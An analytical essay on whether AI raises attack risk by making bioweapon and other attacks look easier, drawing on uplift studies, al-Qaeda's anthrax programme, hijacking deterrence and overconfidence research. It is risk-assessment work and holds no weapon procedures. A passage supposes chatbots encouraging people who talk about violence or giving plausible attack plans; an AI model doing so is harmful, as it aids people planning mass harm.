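# How AI could increase the number of attempted attacks by making them look easier

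## Two ways AI can raise the risk of attack

Ever since chatbots could answer questions about chemistry, biology and computer code, governments and AI companies have worried that chatbots could help people carry out attacks such as bombings, cybercrime, and the use of biological or chemical weapons. Researchers use the term "uplift" for the increase in risk or ability that comes from having AI, compared with having only other tools such as the internet.

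AI could lead to more attacks by making each attempt more likely to succeed or by causing more attempts. An attempt here is a sustained effort to carry out an attack, beyond talk or curiosity. The best-known experiments test whether AI improves an attacker's chances, but not whether it increases the number of people who try. The second question matters most if AI gives attackers little practical help.

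### The case that AI makes little difference

Biological attacks are very rare. In Transformer's early 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says there have been fewer than a couple of dozen in all of history. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, so plenty of people have relevant skills, but almost none of them want to use those skills to kill. The few people who do want to commit terrorism rarely have the training or resources for a biological weapon.

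Someone who wants to carry out an attack still has to get past several barriers that can make the attempt fail or stop. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain that runs from a malicious intention, through an idea and biological data, to a living agent that the attacker must grow, test and release. Information helps mostly with the early steps. The later steps require specialist training, laboratory equipment and materials, and the paper cites estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access. Policing is another barrier. A 2026 forum essay on the history of biological weapons, *my best 11,600-word guess*, sorts failed plots into those undone by technical incompetence and those the authorities discovered. On this view, a chatbot that gives better advice removes only one of these barriers.

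Early experiments fitted this view. In one that Peppin and colleagues review, RAND, an American research institute, had 45 people plan a hypothetical biological attack. All of them could use the internet, and some also had a chatbot. The plans made with a chatbot did not score significantly higher. OpenAI ran a similar study with 100 people and also found no statistically significant benefit.

More recent trials on planning have produced different results. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), by the AI company Anthropic, reports trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 model scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans contained substantially fewer critical failures. Anthropic also argues that the material barriers are weakening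 as biotechnology becomes cheaper and more standardised.

Laboratory work has proved harder for AI to help with. Transformer reports that the nonprofit Active Site asked 153 novices to attempt five biology tasks in a real laboratory, some with a language model from mid-2025 and others with just the internet. Only 5–7% of each group completed the three core tasks. This is decent support for the barrier argument, although the models are now well over a year old.

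### The reply: more people may try

Even if the barrier argument is right and AI doesn't change the success rate per attempt, attacks could become more common if more people attempted them. People made this point early in forum debates about AI and bioterrorism. Someone who wants to cause mass harm might spend a couple of hours with an uncensored chatbot and conclude that biology was a feasible way to do it. More people would then try, even if the project still took a lot of time and money.

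The arithmetic is simple:

expected successful attacks = attempts × success rate per attempt

Suppose ten people a year attempt an attack, and each has a 2% chance of succeeding. On average, 0.2 attacks succeed each year, or one every five years. If AI doubles the success rate to 4%, the average rises to 0.4 a year. It also rises to 0.4 if AI leaves the success rate at 2% but doubles the number of attempts to twenty. If AI doubles both, the effects multiply and the average rises to 0.8.

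Volume uplift is the number of attempts with AI divided by the number without it. Efficacy uplift is the success rate per attempt with AI divided by the rate without it. In the example where AI increases both the number of attempts and the success rate, each uplift equals 2.

AI could greatly increase the number of attempted attacks even if it influences very few people, because so few people attempt attacks now. If ten people in a population of 100 million attempt an attack each year, AI would double the number of attempts by leading ten more people to try.

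Experiments like RAND's cannot detect this. The researchers recruited every participant and told them all to make a plan, so the number of "attempts" was the same with or without AI. A null result in such a study is evidence about efficacy uplift and leaves volume uplift open. (It may not even capture all of the efficacy uplift: Anthropic lists "actor persistence" among the real-world factors that its own text-based trials leave out.)

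The 10,000 people who earn biology PhDs each year have the skill to attack but don't want to. Their restraint doesn't settle the matter either, because the reply concerns people who want to attack but lack the skill. Whether the reply holds depends on why those people don't try now. If a biological weapon looks hopelessly difficult to them, a chatbot that makes one look manageable could add attempts. If they would rather use a gun, or have never considered biology, it would add few. In Transformer, Batalis raises the related doubt that, with so few past attacks to study, it is hard to say whether a lack of knowledge or something else stops people.

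Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in an essay that Transformer quotes that there may be a large number of malicious but otherwise average people, and that if they gain an easy way to kill millions, sooner or later one of them will do it. His argument assumes that AI really does make such an attack easy. The basic form of the reply assumes only that the attack looks easier to the person considering it.

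### From considering an attack to carrying one out

Peppin and colleagues' chain starts with someone who already intends to attack, then traces the material. Tracing the person instead makes it easier to see where AI could add attempts. The table below does this with invented numbers, chosen to match the example above over ten years, with 100 attempts, of which 2% succeed.

| Stage | People who reach it | What AI could change |
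|---|---|---|
| Considers an attack | 10,000 | |
| Starts | 100 | The project seems feasible, so more people begin |
| Persists | 50 | Discouraged people keep going |
| Acts | 20 | A wish, or a half-finished plan, becomes an act |
| Succeeds | 2 | Better help raises the odds of success |

In this example, 9,900 of the 10,000 people who consider an attack never start, which is the largest drop at any stage. Some have moral doubts, fear prison or lose interest, but others may decide that an attack is too difficult for them. That decision depends on perceived difficulty, which is what they believe, rightly or wrongly, about the time, cost and odds of success. A chatbot could make an attack seem easier by setting out a plausible-looking plan, even if the plan would not work.

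People who start working on an attack run into problems. Anthropic points out that a sufficiently advanced AI model may be able to give real-time assistance to someone who gets stuck in a complex and unfamiliar process, which a website cannot do. Good assistance improves the person's chances of success. Even poor assistance may keep them trying for longer if it is encouraging, which gives them more time to solve the problem but also gives the police more time to find them.

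AI could also affect whether someone who wants to carry out an attack, or is ready to, goes ahead with it. This influence would depend less on technical advice than on how a chatbot responds to someone who talks about violence. Encouragement could matter just before the attack, or much earlier, when the person is deciding whether to begin.

The rates at which people pass each stage multiply, so raising any one of them by the same proportion has the same effect on the number of successful attacks. If 75 of the 100 starters persist rather than 50, and the later rates don't change, 30 people act and three succeed. If 50 persist but 30 of them act rather than 20, three people also succeed.

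However, "everything afterwards stays in proportion" is a strong assumption. Newcomers, the people who start an attempt only because AI is available, may well be less capable or less committed than those who would have tried anyway. Ten extra attempts by people with almost no chance of succeeding add almost nothing to the expected number of attacks, so the strength of the barriers matters for this half of the problem too.

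### What counts as an attempt

Whether AI has caused more attempts depends partly on what a researcher counts as an attempt. In the table, two attacks succeed. Counting everyone who starts gives 100 attempts and a 2% success rate, while counting only those who persist gives 50 attempts and a 4% success rate.

If AI keeps more people going, so that 75 persist instead of 50, both researchers expect three attacks. The one who counts starters still has 100 attempts and concludes that the success rate has risen from 2% to 3%. The one who counts persisters has 50% more attempts and the same success rate as before. They would disagree about whether AI had increased the number of attempts, even though they agree about what people did.

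Published risk models differ on how long an effort must last to count as an attempt. One counts only efforts of more than two weeks, and another counts efforts of about a month or more. Someone who gives up after three weeks has made an attempt under the first rule but not the second. If AI help shortens a six-week project to ten days, neither model would count it, although it is no less dangerous than before.

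Retries cause a similar problem. Suppose someone using AI keeps trying until they succeed or have failed five times, with a 2% chance of success each time. A researcher can record this as up to five attempts at 2% each, or as one attempt with a chance of just under 10%. If the person would have quit after one failure without AI, counting tries gives a volume uplift of almost 5 and no efficacy uplift, while counting people attributes the whole increase to efficacy.

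Either method works if the researcher uses it for both the number of attempts and the success rate. Taking the two figures from different sources risks mixing the methods. For example, multiplying five tries by the 10% chance that the whole series succeeds would overstate the risk about fivefold.

### The idea in company frameworks

AI companies have written a version of this idea into their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) sets out which model capabilities require special safeguards. A model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it can give novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. OpenAI describes the associated risk as a significantly increased "likelihood and frequency" of biological or chemical terror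 events by non-state actors.

"Frequency" here refers to attacks, not attempts, so it could rise because more people try or because more of them succeed. OpenAI does not specify which it expects, and the threshold concerns only what a model can help a novice do. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. The objection is fair, because nobody can estimate how many attacks to expect from a "High" model without knowing what share of novices it would enable and how many would try.

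One of the cybersecurity risks OpenAI names is AI "scaling the volume of existing cyberattacks". This could happen without any new attackers, if existing attackers automate their work and each launch more attacks. So the distinction between the number of attackers and the number of attempts matters even more for cybercrime than for biological weapons.

A companion document from May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers the company's legal obligations in California and the European Union. Its biological and chemical thresholds do not mention the frequency of attacks, but it lists "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" as a way AI could enable them. Lower barriers could lead new people to attempt attacks, though the phrase also covers people who would have tried anyway and failed.

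OpenAI has since said that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, largely because of its newest models' cybersecurity capabilities (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, August 2026). OpenAI still used the High and Critical levels for biology in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), and both GPT-6.2 models received a High rating for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

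If High still means what it did in 2025, OpenAI would expect these models to make such attacks more frequent without safeguards. But the company has also given the rating as a precaution. In *ChatGPT agent*, its safety report on an earlier product, OpenAI applied the High rating while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

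## How perceived difficulty affects the decision to start

Some people who consider an attack may never start because it looks too hard. Criminologists and security researchers began studying how difficulty affects would-be attackers long before chatbots existed, and we can use their work to roughly test this idea.

### A simple decision rule

Would-be attackers weigh what they hope to achieve against what they would have to give up. A simple version of the decision looks like this:

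a person starts if p × V > C + A

Here p is the person's own estimate of the chance of success, and V is how much they value success. C is the time, money and risk of prison they expect the project to involve. A is the appeal of the best alternative, which could be an easier kind of attack or no attack at all. Perceived difficulty consists of p and C. The actual chance of success isn't in the rule because it affects only what happens after the person starts.

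Criminologists use a similar rule. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) predicts that a crime becomes more likely when p × benefits exceeds (1 − p) × costs, where p is again the offender's own estimate of the chance of success. This version counts the costs only if the crime fails, which suits a hijacker whose main worry is arrest. Someone who spends a year in a makeshift laboratory loses that year even if the attack succeeds, so the rule here counts the cost in full.

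People can have very different beliefs about how difficult an attack would be. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a GovAI report, compares two people who are thinking about building a biological weapon. One expects it to take a year, with a 1% chance of success. The other expects it to take three months, with a 20% chance, and so seems more likely to try. The first person expects a 0.083% chance of success per month of work and the second expects 6.7%, which is 80 times as high because the odds are 20 times better and the work takes a quarter of the time.

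If everything in the rule is measured in months of work and the alternative has no appeal (A = 0), the pessimist starts only if V is above 1,200, meaning that they would give more than a hundred years of work for a guaranteed success. The optimist starts if V is above 15, so the pessimist's threshold is 80 times as high. If each of them has an alternative worth 12 months of work, the thresholds rise to 2,400 and 75, and the ratio falls to 32. With a very attractive alternative, the ratio approaches 20, because the difference in how long they expect the work to take hardly matters.

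Few people explicitly weigh their odds of success against the effort required before committing a crime, and some attackers are too angry or deluded to weigh much at all. This model of the decision is still useful if people become more willing to start as the odds improve and the required effort falls. But it leaves out that people can start without intending to finish. Trying for a week takes very little effort, so the decision to start may depend mostly on how hard the first steps look.

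### How many people are close to starting

We can't predict from the rule alone how many extra attempts a change in belief would cause, because that also depends on how many people are just short of the threshold.

Suppose again that 10,000 people consider an attack and 100 of them start. Each person has a minimum chance of success that would persuade them to start, (C + A) / V, and they all currently believe the chance is 1%. The table gives two invented populations that fit this description.

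| Minimum chance of success needed | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or less | 100 | 100 |
| Above 1%, up to 5% | 400 | 0 |
| Above 5%, up to 20% | 500 | 50 |
| Above 20%, or would never start | 9,000 | 9,850 |

If a chatbot convinces everyone that the chance of success is 5%, the number of attempts rises from 100 to 500 in population A and stays at 100 in population B. If everyone believes the chance is 20%, there are 1,000 attempts in A and 150 in B.

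Before the chatbot arrives, both populations make 100 attempts. Researchers therefore can't use the number of past attempts to work out how strongly people would respond to a change in perceived difficulty. They have to look for times when the difficulty changed, or seemed to, and see what people did.

### Awareness, odds and cost

A person may decide to attempt an attack because they learn that a method exists, because they come to think it is more likely to work, or because they come to think it takes less money or effort. These changes in belief can have quite different effects.

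Someone who has never thought of using a biological weapon has no opinion about whether an attack would succeed. Once they hear of the idea, they may consider it and then dismiss it as too hard. Awareness alone leads to more attempts only among people who already want to do this kind of harm and who find the chance of success, and what the attack would demand of them, acceptable.

Expecting an attack to take less work won't persuade someone to start if they think it is too unlikely to succeed. Suppose someone with V = 200 believes they have a 1% chance of success, expects 12 months of work, and has an alternative worth 10 months. Their p × V is 2, far below the 22 they would need to start. Even if the attack took no work, they would choose the alternative, since 2 is less than 10. If they believed their chance was 20%, p × V would be 40 and they would start. But someone who values a successful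 attack less than the alternative would never start, however easy it looked.

A single conversation with a chatbot could suggest a method, make it sound workable and shorten the time a person expects it to take, which would make it hard to tell which of these changes influenced the decision to start. Evidence from before AI has much the same problem, because news of a weapon usually comes with claims about how well it works and how hard it is to make.

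### Al-Qaeda's anthrax programme

Al-Qaeda left an unusually direct record of why it became interested in biological weapons. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna discuss this interest in a 2009 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, drawing partly on files from two computers that Wall Street Journal reporter Alan Cullison bought in Kabul. The seller said the computers had been stolen from the office of Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee.

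On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, one of the group's leaders, sent Atif a message about a book he had been reading on these weapons. He wrote that despite the weapons' extreme danger, the group had become aware of them only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that they were simple to make from easily available materials. Zawahiri considered them as destructive as nuclear weapons and very hard to defend against. He thought finding a specialist would be the quickest and cheapest way to proceed.

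Pita and Gunaratna suggest that this enemy may have been William Cohen, the US defense secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. Someone allegedly found a photograph in Afghanistan of him with the bag. George Tenet, a former CIA director, says instead that al-Qaeda became interested after Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin in 1995.

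Zawahiri and Atif started their programme in May 1999. They called it "al-Zabadi", or yogurt, and gave it a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. They recruited Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani microbiologist, who travelled to Europe to look for supplies and contacts. In his letters to Zawahiri he complained about the lack of money, admitted that he had failed to get a dangerous strain of the bacterium, and asked for funds to try in another country. Zawahiri was unhappy with his results and his attitude, and dismissed him in 2000.

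Al-Qaeda then turned to Jemaah Islamiyah, an allied group in Southeast Asia, which supplied Yazid Sufaat, a former captain in the Malaysian army's medical corps with a bachelor's degree from a Californian university. Sufaat continued the work at a laboratory in Kandahar until the US-led invasion of October 2001 forced al-Qaeda to abandon it. He moved to Pakistan and then Indonesia, where he asked a Jemaah Islamiyah leader's relative who worked at a microbiology institute to help him restart. The relative refused, and Malaysian police arrested Sufaat that December.

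Experts disagree about how close the programme came to success. Pita and Gunaratna describe a poorly funded effort that kept failing to recruit the scientists it needed. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, writes that Rauf and Sufaat obtained anthrax strains and that only the invasion stopped them. Harmouch also quotes Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who led the CIA's work on the subject, calling the wider weapons programme methodical and professional. Both accounts agree that the group started the programme.

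The case is suggestive evidence for the decision rule. Zawahiri, who had the power to start a programme, wrote that his enemies' talk of simple production had caught his attention, and he started one within weeks. The tiny budget also fits the rule, because if he believed that anthrax was cheap, he could afford to try it without being confident that it would work. The same belief may have damaged the programme, given Rauf's complaints about money.

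But al-Qaeda already wanted weapons of this kind. Osama bin Laden had called acquiring them a religious duty in 1998, and according to Harmouch the group paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan during the 1990s. Many other people must have seen Cohen with his bag of sugar and not started an anthrax programme. In terms of the rule, al-Qaeda had a very high V and needed only a small push. Zawahiri mentions awareness, ease of production and destructive power almost together, so we can't tell from his message which of them mattered. It is also one man's explanation, offered in passing.

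Al-Qaeda's leaders have repeatedly discussed difficulty. Harmouch describes a book that Abu Muhammad al-Masri, a senior figure in the group, wrote in 2020 and al-Qaeda published in 2022. In it, he urged jihadist groups to pursue weapons of mass destruction, asserted that the raw materials were "not difficult" to obtain, and predicted that the groups would be able to get such weapons within a few years. These claims could be propaganda, but even if he didn't believe them, he evidently thought that telling readers the weapons were attainable would help persuade them to try.

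### Airline hijackings before and after passenger screening

One group's correspondence can't show how would-be attackers in general respond to difficulty. Aircraft hijackings are better evidence, because they were once common and governments made them much harder within a few years.

Dugan, LaFree and Piquero collected records of 1,101 attempted hijackings around the world between 1931 and 2003. Their statistical analysis covers 826 attempts between 1947 and 1985, for which they had more detail. They measured the number of days from each attempt to the next. If a security measure deterred people, the gaps between attempts should have grown.

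Hijackings had surged in the late 1960s. There were 39 on flights from US airports in 1969 and 64 on flights from other countries in 1970. Many hijackers wanted to go to Cuba, which made hijacking a crime in October 1970. In January 1972 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to screen passengers and baggage more tightly. In January and February 1973, American airports introduced metal detectors and police at passenger checkpoints, and the United States and Cuba agreed to return or prosecute hijackers. The 1973 measures came so close together that Dugan and colleagues had to analyse them as a single package.

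The table shows the results for that package, converted into percentage changes in the rate of new attempts after allowing for other factors, including a general rise over time.

| Type of hijacking | Change in rate of attempts after early 1973 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| All | −61% | Yes |
| From US airports | −80% | Yes |
| From other countries | −48% | Yes |
| Non-terrorist | −63% | Yes |
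| Terrorist | −47% | No |

An earlier study by Landes, which Dugan and colleagues summarise, estimated that 41 to 67 more hijackings of mainly US aircraft would have taken place from 1973 to 1976 if mandatory screening had not come in and the chance of arrest had stayed at its 1972 level. Eleven took place, so by that estimate hijackers would otherwise have made roughly five to seven times as many attempts.

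The 1972 screening order had no such effect, and hijackings from US airports rose for a time after it. Dugan and colleagues suggest that would-be hijackers were more likely to know about the metal detectors and police introduced in 1973 because these were more visible. A simpler explanation is that hijackers noticed the 1972 order too but saw that it changed little, and this possibility weakens the case as evidence that perceptions matter. In the study's results, the 1972 order made no detectable difference to a hijacker's chance of success, while the 1973 package cut the estimated chance on flights from US airports from 30% to 5%.

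Hijackers' response to other people's successes is clearer evidence that beliefs were involved. Dugan and colleagues found that new attempts came sooner after a cluster of successful hijackings, but not after a cluster of attempts in general. They also describe a 1986 study by Holden, which found that each successful hijacking for ransom in the United States led to an average of two more attempts, typically after about six weeks. Each successful hijacking for transport led to an average of 0.75 more. Failed attempts had no measurable effect. Failed hijackings remind people that hijacking is an option too, so the difference suggests that would-be hijackers were also learning about the odds of success. However, the difference may instead be because successes received more publicity.

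The data don't show whether terrorists were less sensitive to difficulty than other hijackers. Dugan and colleagues had predicted that terrorists would respond less to security measures, and they conclude that the policies had no significant effect on terrorist hijackings. But their sample contains only 123 such hijackings, so the estimate is very imprecise and is compatible with anything from a fall of about three quarters to a small rise. The difference between terrorists and other hijackers was not statistically significant either, and the researchers call the support for their prediction weak.

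A bigger problem with the study is that the FAA counted a hijacking only if the person got past the airline's security gate. A would-be hijacker stopped at the metal detector with a gun would not appear in the figures. Part of the 80% fall could therefore be attempts that security stopped early, and the rest people who never tried. Dugan and colleagues don't separate the two, and they had no information on what hijackers believed.

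Governments were also making a familiar crime harder, whereas the worry about AI is that it makes an unfamiliar one look easier. People who give up an option when it becomes difficult won't necessarily take up a new one when it becomes easy. Still, the hijacking studies show that attempts at a serious, dangerous crime can change severalfold in a few years without any sign that far fewer people had grievances or needed money.

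### Deterring terrorists by making failure likely

If terrorists consider their chances of success when deciding whether to attack, governments can deter them by making failure more likely. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many people doubted that terrorists could be deterred. President George W. Bush said in June 2002 that deterrence "means nothing against shadowy terrorist networks", and Levi (2004), in *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism*, reported that most American foreign-policy thinkers agreed.

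Bush was talking about retaliation, which deters by threatening the attacker with punishment. A network without territory offers little to retaliate against, and a suicide bomber doesn't fear prison but does have reason to care whether the bomb will go off. A defender can therefore discourage an attack by making it unlikely to achieve its aim, which political scientists call deterrence by denial. *Deterrence by Denial*, a book edited by Alex Wilner and Andreas Wenger, includes defence and resilience among the means of denial. Wilner had argued in a 2008 paper, *Global Counterterrorism*, that the pessimism about deterrence rested on a mistaken picture of terrorists as irrational, suicidal fanatics.

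Michael Levi's book *On Nuclear Terrorism* applies similar thinking to nuclear attacks. As a review for the Arms Control Association explains, terrorists would have to obtain a weapon or the material for one, build the weapon if necessary, deliver it and detonate it. They would have to succeed at every step. Levi calls this "Murphy's Law of Nuclear Terrorism", meaning that whatever can go wrong for the terrorists might well go wrong.

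Several weak defences can add up to a strong one. For example, if a group has an 80% chance of completing each of four steps, its overall chance of success is 41%. Defences that reduce each chance to 60% lower the overall chance to 13%, although the group would still expect to get past any single defence. In the decision rule, p has fallen by about two thirds, but this deters the group only if its members know how far their odds have fallen. If they judge each step separately and find it manageable, they may start anyway, and the defences then only reduce their chance of success.

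The near-absence of nuclear plots fits the theory. *Fear and Nuclear Terrorism*, an article on the website of Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, describes evidence of any terrorist group working seriously to acquire nuclear weapons as virtually nonexistent, though Harmouch's account of al-Qaeda's uranium purchase is hard to reconcile with this. The article says that such a project takes a great deal of time, money and expertise, might not produce a working weapon, and would require a group to set aside some of its more immediate goals. In the decision rule, these correspond to a high C, a low p and a high A. But there would be just as little evidence if terrorists had no interest in nuclear weapons, so the absence of plots doesn't prove that difficulty is the reason.

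Al-Qaeda considered the difficulty of the September 11 attacks when planning them, but went ahead anyway. Righetti notes, citing the official commission on the attacks, that the group was at first sceptical of using several aircraft because of the plan's "scale and complexity".

### How few people want such attacks

If almost nobody wants to kill on a huge scale, making it look easier will add few attempts. The historical record is consistent with such intent being rare. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral*, a 2022 article on COVID-19 and bioterrorism, counts only 38 biological attacks among the more than 200,000 terrorist events that the Global Terrorism Database lists for 1970 to 2019. Some people behind biological attacks were not trying to kill anyone. The Rajneeshee cult, for example, carried out its 1984 attack in Oregon to keep people from voting in a local election.

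Righetti, who interviewed biosecurity experts and reviewed the literature, gives several reasons for the low numbers. Most terrorists don't try to kill as many people as possible. They may want attention for a cause, and a bombing or an assassination is a much easier way to get it. A contagious disease could also kill the attackers' own supporters. Al-Qaeda and ISIS directed their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person.

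According to Righetti, only 25% of terrorist attacks in Europe and 11% in the United States kill anyone. Righetti assumes that most attackers mean to kill and takes the figures as a sign of poor planning. If many attackers don't mean to kill, the figures would instead support the view that few terrorists want mass casualties.

Attackers who do want to kill have simpler weapons available. In *Does Intent Equal Capability*, a 2005 study of al-Qaeda's manuals and statements, Salama and Hansell found evidence of many attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but no reported case of an affiliate using one in an attack. They expected the group to keep using conventional weapons in unconventional ways. For such a group, A is high, and as long as bombs and guns serve its purposes, it has little reason to take on a hard scientific project, even one that has become somewhat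 easier.

For a few people, difficulty may be the main obstacle to a biological attack, because no bomb or gun could do what they want. In the 1970s, a Chicago group called RISE sought biological weapons to kill most of humanity and repopulate the Earth with enlightened environmentalists. Righetti lists doomsday cults, extreme environmentalists and people who oppose human reproduction among those who might want an epidemic, and adds that attackers who act alone have fewer allies to worry about harming. Some experts thought that Aum Shinrikyo and Ted Kaczynski, the American "Unabomber", might have pursued viruses if modern biology had been more accessible to them.

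Almost all the experts Righetti consulted agreed that the wish to cause an epidemic is exceptionally rare, though several thought attempts were plausible as "once-in-a-generation" events. Righetti judges that biology PhDs are about ten times as likely to try as other science graduates, partly because they know more about the option and have a better chance of succeeding. This is an informed guess, as nobody has measured how people respond to perceived difficulty in this context.

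COVID-19 showed terrorists that a virus could kill millions of people and disrupt almost every part of life. Yet according to Righetti, who cites a RAND study, the pandemic did not seem to make biological weapons more prominent in the thinking of ISIS or al-Qaeda. In its summary of the study, *Implications of the Pandemic for Terrorist Interest in Biological Weapons*, RAND says both groups are unlikely to pursue these weapons, "given the difficulties involved and easier alternatives".

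This counts against the idea that awareness alone produces attempts. It is weaker evidence about perceived difficulty, because the pandemic showed how much harm a virus can do without making one look easier to produce. RAND's explanation includes both difficulty and the availability of easier alternatives, and those alternatives would remain even if a chatbot persuaded a group that the science was manageable.

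Harmouch is less reassured, noting that al-Qaeda's publications dwelt on how an "invisible enemy" had ruined major economies and pinned down armies. Such commentary shows that the group noticed the damage, but not that it was close to starting a programme.

Members of small cults and individuals acting alone are the people most likely to respond if an attack looks easier. The RAND study provides very little evidence about them because it covered two large organisations, ISIS and al-Qaeda. Both are less likely to respond, since they have supporters whom an epidemic could kill. *Going Viral* predicted that the pandemic would make most terrorist groups less interested in biological weapons and a few apocalyptic ones more interested, possibly decades later.

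## Whether AI makes hard projects look easier than they are

A chatbot could have a larger effect on how hard an attack seems to someone than on their ability to carry it out. It could even make the attack seem easier while making them less able to do it, or the reverse.

AI could change how hard a project looks in three ways. It could raise a user's confidence and ability together, as when a beginner learns a real skill from a chatbot. It could raise confidence alone, perhaps because the chatbot writes a polished plan that would fail and the user can't tell. Or it could make the project look harder, for example if the chatbot refuses to help, explains what would go wrong, or leaves the user afraid that someone is monitoring the conversation.

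The table compares these cases using population A from the previous section, in which 100 people start if everyone thinks the chance of success is 1%, and 500 start if everyone thinks it is 5%. The assumptions are that the actual chance is 1% without AI, and that half of the original 100 give up if the project looks harder.

| What AI does | Believed chance | Actual chance | Attempts | Expected successes |
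|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no AI) | 1% | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| Improves belief and ability | 5% | 5% | 500 | 25 |
| Improves belief alone | 5% | 1% | 500 | 5 |
| Makes the project look harder | 0.5% | 1% | 50 | 0.5 |

If people become more confident of success but no more capable, the expected number of successful attacks rises fivefold. This assumes that the 400 newcomers are as capable as the original 100, which probably overestimates them.

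Chatbots can make people both more capable and more confident in their abilities. Someone might become twice as capable but feel ten times as capable, so a useful experiment has to measure both actual and perceived ability.

### What beginners can do and what they think they can do

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) did measure both. The study was a collaboration between the AI company Scale AI, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and two universities.

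The researchers recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten, mostly from the humanities and social sciences, answered written questions over two months, alternating between using chatbots and using only the internet. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one coding task each, with or without chatbots. The tasks came from eight sets of test questions on subjects such as troubleshooting laboratory work, and participants did all of them on a computer. They had an hour and a half for many of the written questions and up to 13 hours for the longest task. Those with AI could use several leading models from mid-2025 and compare the models' answers. Every 30 minutes, participants submitted their best answer so far and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 100.

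Chatbots raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a 4.16-fold improvement (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure compares the odds of a right answer. The share of right answers rose about 3.5-fold. Beginners with chatbots also beat experts who had no AI on three of the four test sets that allowed a comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. So chatbots did improve the beginners' ability on these tasks, but the beginners still got most answers wrong.

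People with chatbots were also much more confident. Their confidence ratings clustered between 90 and 100, while the internet-only group's were more spread out. Both groups were overconfident. When participants said they were 100% sure, their accuracy averaged about 45% with chatbots and 35% without.

Chatbot users who felt certain were more likely to be right than internet users who felt certain, but chatbots also made more people feel certain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 out of 100 internet users and 60 out of 100 chatbot users are certain of their answers. At the study's accuracy rates, 13 internet users and 33 chatbot users would be certain but wrong. The number of attempts depends more on how many people are wrongly certain than on how often people who feel certain are right.

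Some of this overconfidence may come from the scoring. Many questions asked participants to pick every correct statement from a list, and someone who missed one could reasonably have felt they mostly understood the problem.

The tasks on which chatbots didn't help are more revealing. On the longest one, people with chatbots did no better than those without (they scored 0.53 against 0.58, a difference that could easily be chance), probably because the researchers had given everyone the most useful scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues report that chatbot users were more confident across all the test sets, which apparently includes this one. On one of the coding tasks, both groups scored zero. A participant with a chatbot wrote afterwards that they "didn't particularly feel stuck at any point", while one without a chatbot called their methods "completely ineffective". This is a single pair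 of comments, but the person without AI had a better idea of how badly the work was going.

The study also measured perceived difficulty fairly directly. Most people in the internet-only group rated their tasks between 8 and 10 for difficulty, and people with chatbots gave lower ratings. Zhang and colleagues also used a language model to classify participants' written comments, and estimated that chatbots increased the share expressing confidence by 33 percentage points but also increased the share expressing frustration by 39. They tentatively suggest that AI doesn't necessarily make a task feel easier. But the estimate for frustration is very imprecise, with an interval from 10 to 65 points, and people can be frustrated by a task they still expect to finish.

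All of these ratings are about a test question that someone was paid to answer. Nobody asked the participants how long a real biology project would take them, how likely it was to work, or whether they would attempt one.

### Misplaced confidence in ordinary work

People can misjudge how much AI helps them, even with ordinary work they know well. Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported a trial of this in their 2025 paper *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen software developers did 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for years, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut their time by 20%, but tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

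Later that year METR began a larger follow-up, described in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for developers who had returned from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits. Neither result was statistically significant, and METR thought the true benefit was probably larger. The developers' belief that AI saved them time was wrong in early 2025 but may well have become right within a year. An attacker's false confidence could likewise become justified as models improve.

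METR doubted its own figures because between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. This is incidental evidence that AI affects which projects people are willing to start. But these were routine tasks that the developers already knew how to do, so many developers may have just been avoiding tedium.

In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Daniela Fernandes and colleagues tested more directly how well people judge their own performance. They asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with the help of ChatGPT. They scored about three points higher than people who had taken the test without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Participants who knew more about AI judged their performance less accurately.

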